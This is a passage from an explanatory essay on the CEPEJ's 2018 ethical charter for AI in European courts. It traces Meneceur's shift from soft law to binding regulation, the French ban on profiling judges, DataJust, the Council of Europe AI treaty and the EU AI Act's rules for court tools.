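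| With the most extreme reservations | Profiling individuals in criminal cases, as COMPAS does; the "quantity-based norm" |

Different uses of a single database of judgments can fall into three of these grades. Suppose that courts award €40,000 on average for a certain injury. Publishing that figure as information produces a compensation scale, which is acceptable if the sample is good. Forecasting the award in a new case from the same data needs more research first. Expecting a judge to award €40,000 because most other judges did creates a quantity-based norm, which the CEPEJ rejects outright because a large number of decisions "cannot add to or act in place of the law".

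This is Meneceur's distinction between describing and prescribing, and "quantity-based norm" is close to his September phrase "norme issue du nombre". Ronsin and Lampos admit that the line between a scale and a prediction can look "relatively sketchy", and they draw it according to the tool's purpose. This has the same weakness as Meneceur's argument, because a busy judge may use the figure in ways its publisher didn't intend.

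The CEPEJ has doubts about profiling judges because differences between courts may come from the area rather than the judge, and because outsiders can't tell how each member of a panel voted when dissents aren't published. It does see merit in giving judges detailed statistics on their own work, for their use alone. This is close to what interested the judges who tried the software in 2017.

### The dispute over judges' names

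Profiling individual judges is only possible if the data include their names. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a public trial before an impartial court, and Ronsin and Lampos accept that judgments should therefore name the judges. They see open data as a separate question, because anyone can process a downloadable database in bulk. Someone could combine it with social network data to guess a judge's politics or religion, and lawyers could use it to choose the most favourable court. Claimants in French press and privacy cases were already choosing courts that seemed to award the highest damages.

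This had already caused trouble in France. Open data from the administrative courts included the names of some presiding judges, and a legal technology firm used the names to work out how often each judge rejected appeals against orders to leave the country. Some commentators took the differences as evidence of bias. Ronsin and Lampos reply that a court near a large detention centre cannot fairly be compared with one that rarely hears such cases, and that the presiding judge is only one member of a panel.

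In Switzerland, where judges are elected, publishing their names helps voters and political groups hold them to account. The European Court of Human Rights lets people search its judgments by judge but does not allow statistics on individual judges. In France, a study mission led by the law professor Loïc Cadiet suggested publishing names for only some kinds of case.

The Charter's study makes two different recommendations about publishing names. In chapter 2, Ronsin and Lampos suggest weighing the value of publication by type of case and level of court, as Cadiet had done. In chapter 10 they go further and suggest banning names from raw databases while leaving them in individual judgments. In October Meneceur dealt with the matter in a footnote, where he cited Cadiet's report and questioned what such statistics would mean. He returned to the difference between publicity and publication in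 a 2019 article.

The French justice reform law of 23 March 2019 allows names to stay in released decisions unless they endanger someone's safety or privacy. But reusing the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices is an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. In *Profiling of judges*, the lawyer Dan Shefet (2020) explains that such profiling is meant to reveal a judge's preferences and perhaps even bias.

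The ban protects judges from crude rankings, but it is stricter than the Charter, which called for more research on profiling. Its wording seems to cover even a researcher who compares named judges to see whether their differences persist after accounting for location and caseload. Ronsin and Lampos had criticised the commentators for skipping this kind of analysis. The wider argument over open data has continued, and Meneceur's December 2025 study has a section on the risks and controversies of open data.

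### Presenting the Charter to the public

The secretariat's presentation note of 4 December 2018 is much milder than the study. In it, the CEPEJ (2018) goes through the five principles and writes that AI in the courts "deserves to be encouraged", provided that it respects fundamental rights. The note doesn't mention predictive justice. In the last paragraphs, the CEPEJ offers to help states and the legal professions apply the principles.

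In early 2019 CEPEJ staff and experts presented the Charter at events across Europe. A list on the Italian site Civile.it places Barbaro at a seminar on open data and automated decisions in Lyon on 8 February. On 14 February the CEPEJ's executive secretary, Stéphane Leyenberger, took part in a Law Society hearing in London on algorithms in the justice system. Ronsin spoke in Paris in March. Meneceur is not among the named speakers, but several entries give no names.

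Barbaro also spoke to Euronews for *AI and predictive justice in Europe*, from January 2019. She discusses software that rates a person's risk of reoffending, not the French products that estimate awards. Euronews reports that she and other experts thought AI made discrimination in court cases worse by ignoring factors such as education, employment and income. Meneceur had made the slightly different complaint that COMPAS gave such factors too little weight.

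Reiling, who had commented on the study, raised another problem in the same report. She feared that courts would lose legitimacy whenever judges did not follow a forecast, because people who had seen it would expect them to.

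## Why did Meneceur call for binding law, and what did the Council of Europe do?

In 2018 Meneceur defended ethical charters as a useful step toward legislation. Two years later he published a book whose subtitle is a plea for international and European regulation. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI in 2024, but in October 2026 it needed four more ratifications to enter into force.

### From charter to plea

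In his October 2018 article, Meneceur addressed the objection, for which he cited the legal historian Pierre Legendre, that charters are soft law, which binds nobody and shows that the state is failing to guarantee rights, and that only treaties, constitutions and statutes can be effective. He replied that binding rules would probably come anyway. Until then, charters could serve as laboratories for gradually learning which rules were essential and which were secondary. They would also leave time for public debate, whereas politicians in a hurry tended to pass digital laws that played only a subsidiary role.

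Meneceur was more critical of the technology companies' ethics. Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were promoting "ethics by design", and he asked whose ethics they meant. He thought any industry's claim to regulate itself raised questions of legitimacy and effectiveness, and he noted that some entrepreneurs' conduct did not match what they said about ethics. The Council of Europe had exchanged letters with eight large technology companies in November 2017 to promote a safe and open internet, but he thought such dialogue had not yet produced a concrete, shared framework.

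Meneceur's draft principles already drew on binding law. He linked the first three to the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights on discrimination, fair trial, effective remedy and private life. He also wanted certified authorities to audit the software, and he suggested new national or European bodies to supervise it, such as "commissariats aux algorithmes" (algorithm commissions). In a footnote, he refers to an interview with Jan Kleijssen, a director at the Council of Europe, and mentions that people were already citing the Council's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, the Oviedo Convention, as a model for AI. The idea of a treaty was therefore circulating in Strasbourg before the Charter existed.

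The titles in his University of Strasbourg curriculum vitae show his emphasis moving from ethical charters to regulation. In a 2018 book chapter he called a European ethical charter "indispensable". In March 2019 he wrote about the lessons of Europe's various AI ethics texts, and the book followed in May 2020. In the title of a May 2021 article on justice and AI, he wrote that trust "naîtra d'une réglementation internationale" (will come from international regulation). This was consistent with his 2018 position, since he had presented charters as preparation for law.

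### The 2020 book

*L'intelligence artificielle en procès* runs to 450 pages and covers the technical foundations of AI, the political problems it raises and possible legal responses. A bookseller lists the book under Garapon, Meneceur and Kleijssen (2020), but the Strasbourg curriculum vitae lists it as Meneceur's own, so the other two probably contributed a preface or afterword. Antoine Garapon had written *Justice digitale* with Jean Lassègue, who commented on the Charter's study, and Meneceur cited that book in 2018.

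According to the listing, AI is everywhere and people present it as a universal solution, so examining it from a European and international point of view is urgent. This continues an argument from the October 2018 article, where Meneceur accused some entrepreneurs of "solutionism", the belief that machine learning can solve every problem. He also warned that societies were drifting from the rule of law towards government by data, without having chosen this democratically.

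Meneceur discussed these subjects with Barbaro at a Strasbourg bookshop on 4 June 2020. According to ActuIA's *What regulation for artificial intelligence?* (2020), they first considered whether the "determinism of the number" was leading towards a "State of the algorithms", a phrase that echoes *État de droit*, the French term for the rule of law. They then discussed examples from justice, policing, health and education, and how states should regulate them.

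The wider range of examples helps explain the call for legislation. The CEPEJ can advise courts, but it has no authority over hospitals, schools or software companies. The wider range also departs from Meneceur's 2018 warning that a general ethics of AI would water down the issues specific to each field. He had cited Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who observed that engineering has no general ethics either.

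Meneceur's employer, the Council of Europe, also had an interest in whether AI law should be binding, because it makes treaties. It already had treaties on data protection (1981), cybercrime (2001) and biomedicine. Meneceur's chapter in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a collection on AI law, begins with the Council's experience of regulating technology. That experience gave him good reason to think a treaty could work, but an official of a treaty-making body was likely to favour one anyway.

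The book won the 2021 prize of the Cercle Montesquieu, an association of French corporate legal directors, according to the Council of Europe's *Yannick Meneceur receives the Cercle Montesquieu 2021 Award* (2021). The prize is for works on business law or managing legal departments. Corporate legal departments were among the main buyers of the software that Meneceur had criticised, so his argument evidently appealed beyond the courts. The prize is not evidence that the book influenced any legislator.

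### DataJust

The DataJust project in France soon provided a test of what binding law can do. A decree of 27 March 2020 authorised the justice ministry to develop an algorithm that would use appeal judgments to produce a reference scale of compensation for bodily injury. Meneceur wrote about the project that September in *La Semaine juridique*, under a title that referred to the "challenges" of AI.

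The CEPEJ's Charter had listed compensation scales among the uses possible with considerable precautions. DataJust resolved one of Meneceur's earlier complaints, since a ministry would control the scale instead of a private firm, but not his worry about averages. An official scale could put more pressure on a judge than a commercial one, because it would come from the state.

Opponents challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which upheld it in December 2021. Binding rules can therefore authorise a doubtful tool as well as forbid one. The ministry abandoned DataJust anyway a few weeks later, after finding it too complex for the resources available. Similar practical difficulties had ended several of the court computing projects that the CEPEJ studied before 2018.

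### How much a charter can do

A non-binding charter leaves less unregulated in the courts than it would elsewhere, because judges must already follow binding rules. A party denied a fair hearing because a judge relied too heavily on software can invoke Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, even if no law mentions AI. The EU's data protection regulation also limits fully automated decisions. People who agree to private online arbitration also keep some protection. Meneceur cites a 1996 human rights decision to show that national courts must keep some control over arbitration. This mattered in practice because e-Court, a Dutch online arbitration service, was facing criticism for making it harder to reach a judge.

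A charter can also become binding without a new statute. Suppose a ministry buys a case-law search tool and copies the Charter's requirement of traceable data into the contract. If the supplier then alters the judgments, it has broken the contract, and the ministry can refuse to pay. This works only where a public body is the customer. An insurer that buys software to set its offers to accident victims doesn't have the same reason to copy the Charter into its contract, and a victim cannot sue under the Charter itself.

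There is also a good case for waiting. France's 2019 ban on profiling judges shows how an early rule can go too far. Early rules can also miss later technology. The grades of use that the CEPEJ set out in 2018 have no entry for software that drafts a judgment, because nobody was yet selling courts a language model. The CEPEJ could fill that gap with new guidelines, whereas amending a treaty would have required many governments to agree.

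Delay also has drawbacks, because private firms can establish their products while lawmakers are still learning. A voluntary text has the least effect on the firms that have the most to gain by ignoring it. The case for binding law is therefore stronger for the private tools used around the courts than for the courts themselves.

### Four kinds of regulation and their definitions of AI

A legislator must also decide what counts as AI. Meneceur co-wrote an article on this problem in the journal *Réseaux* in 2022. Cairn.info gives its English title as "Four shades of AI regulation" and lists the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid and the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha among his co-authors.

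The article describes four debates that are all called AI regulation. The first is about whether people could keep the goals of a future superintelligence in line with their own. In the second, researchers develop technical methods for testing and certifying their systems. In the third, campaigners and critics denounce the harm that existing systems do to fundamental rights and the power they give to those who run them. The fourth is about European market law, which treats AI as a product that has to be safe before anyone sells it.

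The definitions conflict because each group wants to control something different. People worried about superintelligence define AI as a machine that could act on its own. Engineers define it as a model whose error rate they can measure. Critics also consider how an institution uses the model, and market regulators need a definition that companies can use to check whether their products are covered. For example, an engineer would ask how often the scores from COMPAS, the American tool that rates the risk of reoffending, are wrong, while a critic would ask why a court was using a private company's score at all.

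The choice of definition has practical effects in the courts. A broad definition of AI might cover the Excel grid that French judges used to calculate compensation for dismissal. A definition limited to machine learning would leave out a hand-written expert system that recommends the same sum. Meneceur puts "AI" in quotation marks throughout his December 2025 study, as shorthand for AI tools. He explains in a footnote that he does this to avoid suggesting that the technology has a personality of its own.

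### The treaty

The Council of Europe prepared its treaty in two stages. The Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) did the preparatory work from 2019. Its progress report opens a collection on AI regulation that the Council's information society department produced in December 2020 (Council of Europe, 2020). The Committee on Artificial Intelligence then drafted and negotiated the text. According to Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty*, all 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel. So did 68 representatives from civil society, universities, industry and international organisations.

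Barbaro's role in this as co-secretary of CAHAI is documented, but Meneceur's part in preparing the treaty is less clear. He worked in the information society department, where he headed the digital development unit by September 2021, and he argued publicly for regulation while CAHAI was at work. This places him close to the preparations but does not show that he drafted any of the treaty.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, and the treaty opened for signature on 5 September. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen signatories are Council member states, and the other six are the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

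Signing does not bind a state to the treaty; it must also ratify. The treaty can enter into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and was still the only one to have done so on 23 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so all three member-state ratifications were still needed. After the fifth ratification, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. If four more signatories, including at least three member states, ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

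The treaty provides the international rules demanded in the book's subtitle, and any country can apply to join. It also covers much of what Meneceur had proposed in 2018. States must act against discrimination, ensure transparency and oversight, and protect judicial independence and access to justice. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest its use. But the treaty has no equivalent of his proposals for free access to training data and for published error rates. States report to a conference of the parties, rather than a new court, which reviews how they apply the treaty.

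The treaty is weakest on the private sector. Its principles apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the principles directly or address the risks through other appropriate measures. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the principles to private companies, Ukraine has opted for other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act.

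A court that hires a company to run forecasting software therefore falls under the full set of principles, but an insurer that uses the same software to decide what to offer a victim might not, depending on the country. Yet a charter has the least force over such private uses, and Meneceur had found in 2018 that they made up most of the market.

### Courts under the EU AI Act

When the EU signed the treaty, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, celebrated by saying "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", Eunews reported. But the treaty sets principles for states, while the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts detailed duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them.

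The Act classes as high risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Systems with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution are also high risk. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, do not count as high risk.

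This classification depends on who uses the software. It covers a tool that suggests a compensation award to a judge, but generally not the same tool used in a law firm, even if the lawyer then quotes the figure in court. The Act therefore does little to stop averages from reaching judges through the parties and gradually becoming norms, as Meneceur fears.

In his December 2025 study, Meneceur expects the Act to impose strict compliance on the public and private sectors over the coming years. The rules for these systems were then due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission had just proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. He also lists changing regulation as one of the obstacles to developing new court software, and finds the Act hard to reconcile with data protection law. This is a significant admission from someone who had campaigned for regulation, and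 it supports his own 2018 warning about legislating in haste.

### How the CEPEJ has used the Charter since 2018

The CEPEJ kept working with soft law throughout the treaty negotiations. In December 2023 it adopted an assessment tool that turns the Charter's five principles into checks that courts and developers can apply to a particular system, and revised the tool in June 2025. A working group on cyberjustice and AI has taken over the subject from the group on quality of justice.

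The CEPEJ's December 2025 guidelines on generative AI for courts apply the older principles to language models. They require tools to comply with the European Convention, the Council's data protection convention, the Framework Convention and the Charter. The Framework Convention was not yet in force, but the CEPEJ's national members still made it part of the standard for court software, although guidelines cannot make it binding on a state that has not ratified it.

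The guidelines are stricter than the Charter about who runs the software. In 2018 the CEPEJ asked for secure environments and certified sources, but it accepted that private firms would supply many of the tools. It now considers it essential that courts use tools suited to judicial work and deploy them under public control, and recommends arrangements that keep data and infrastructure under sovereign control. This partly addresses Meneceur's doubts about relying on private firms.

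Practice in the courts may differ from this. Meneceur reports that French court staff discreetly use commercial products to cope with their workload, which is known as "shadow IT" or "shadow AI". A clerk who pastes a case file into a public chatbot defeats the purpose of sovereign infrastructure, and clerks are more likely to do this if the official tools are slow or missing.

The CEPEJ has also learned more about the tools courts use. The inventory in the Charter's study listed only eight products. The CEPEJ now runs a resource centre that collects examples of AI and other digital tools in European judicial systems and publishes an annual report on them. In the 2026 edition, the CEPEJ says this work supports the Framework Convention by identifying the AI systems in use and encouraging debate about them. But such an inventory is unlikely to include tools that staff use without telling their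 managers.
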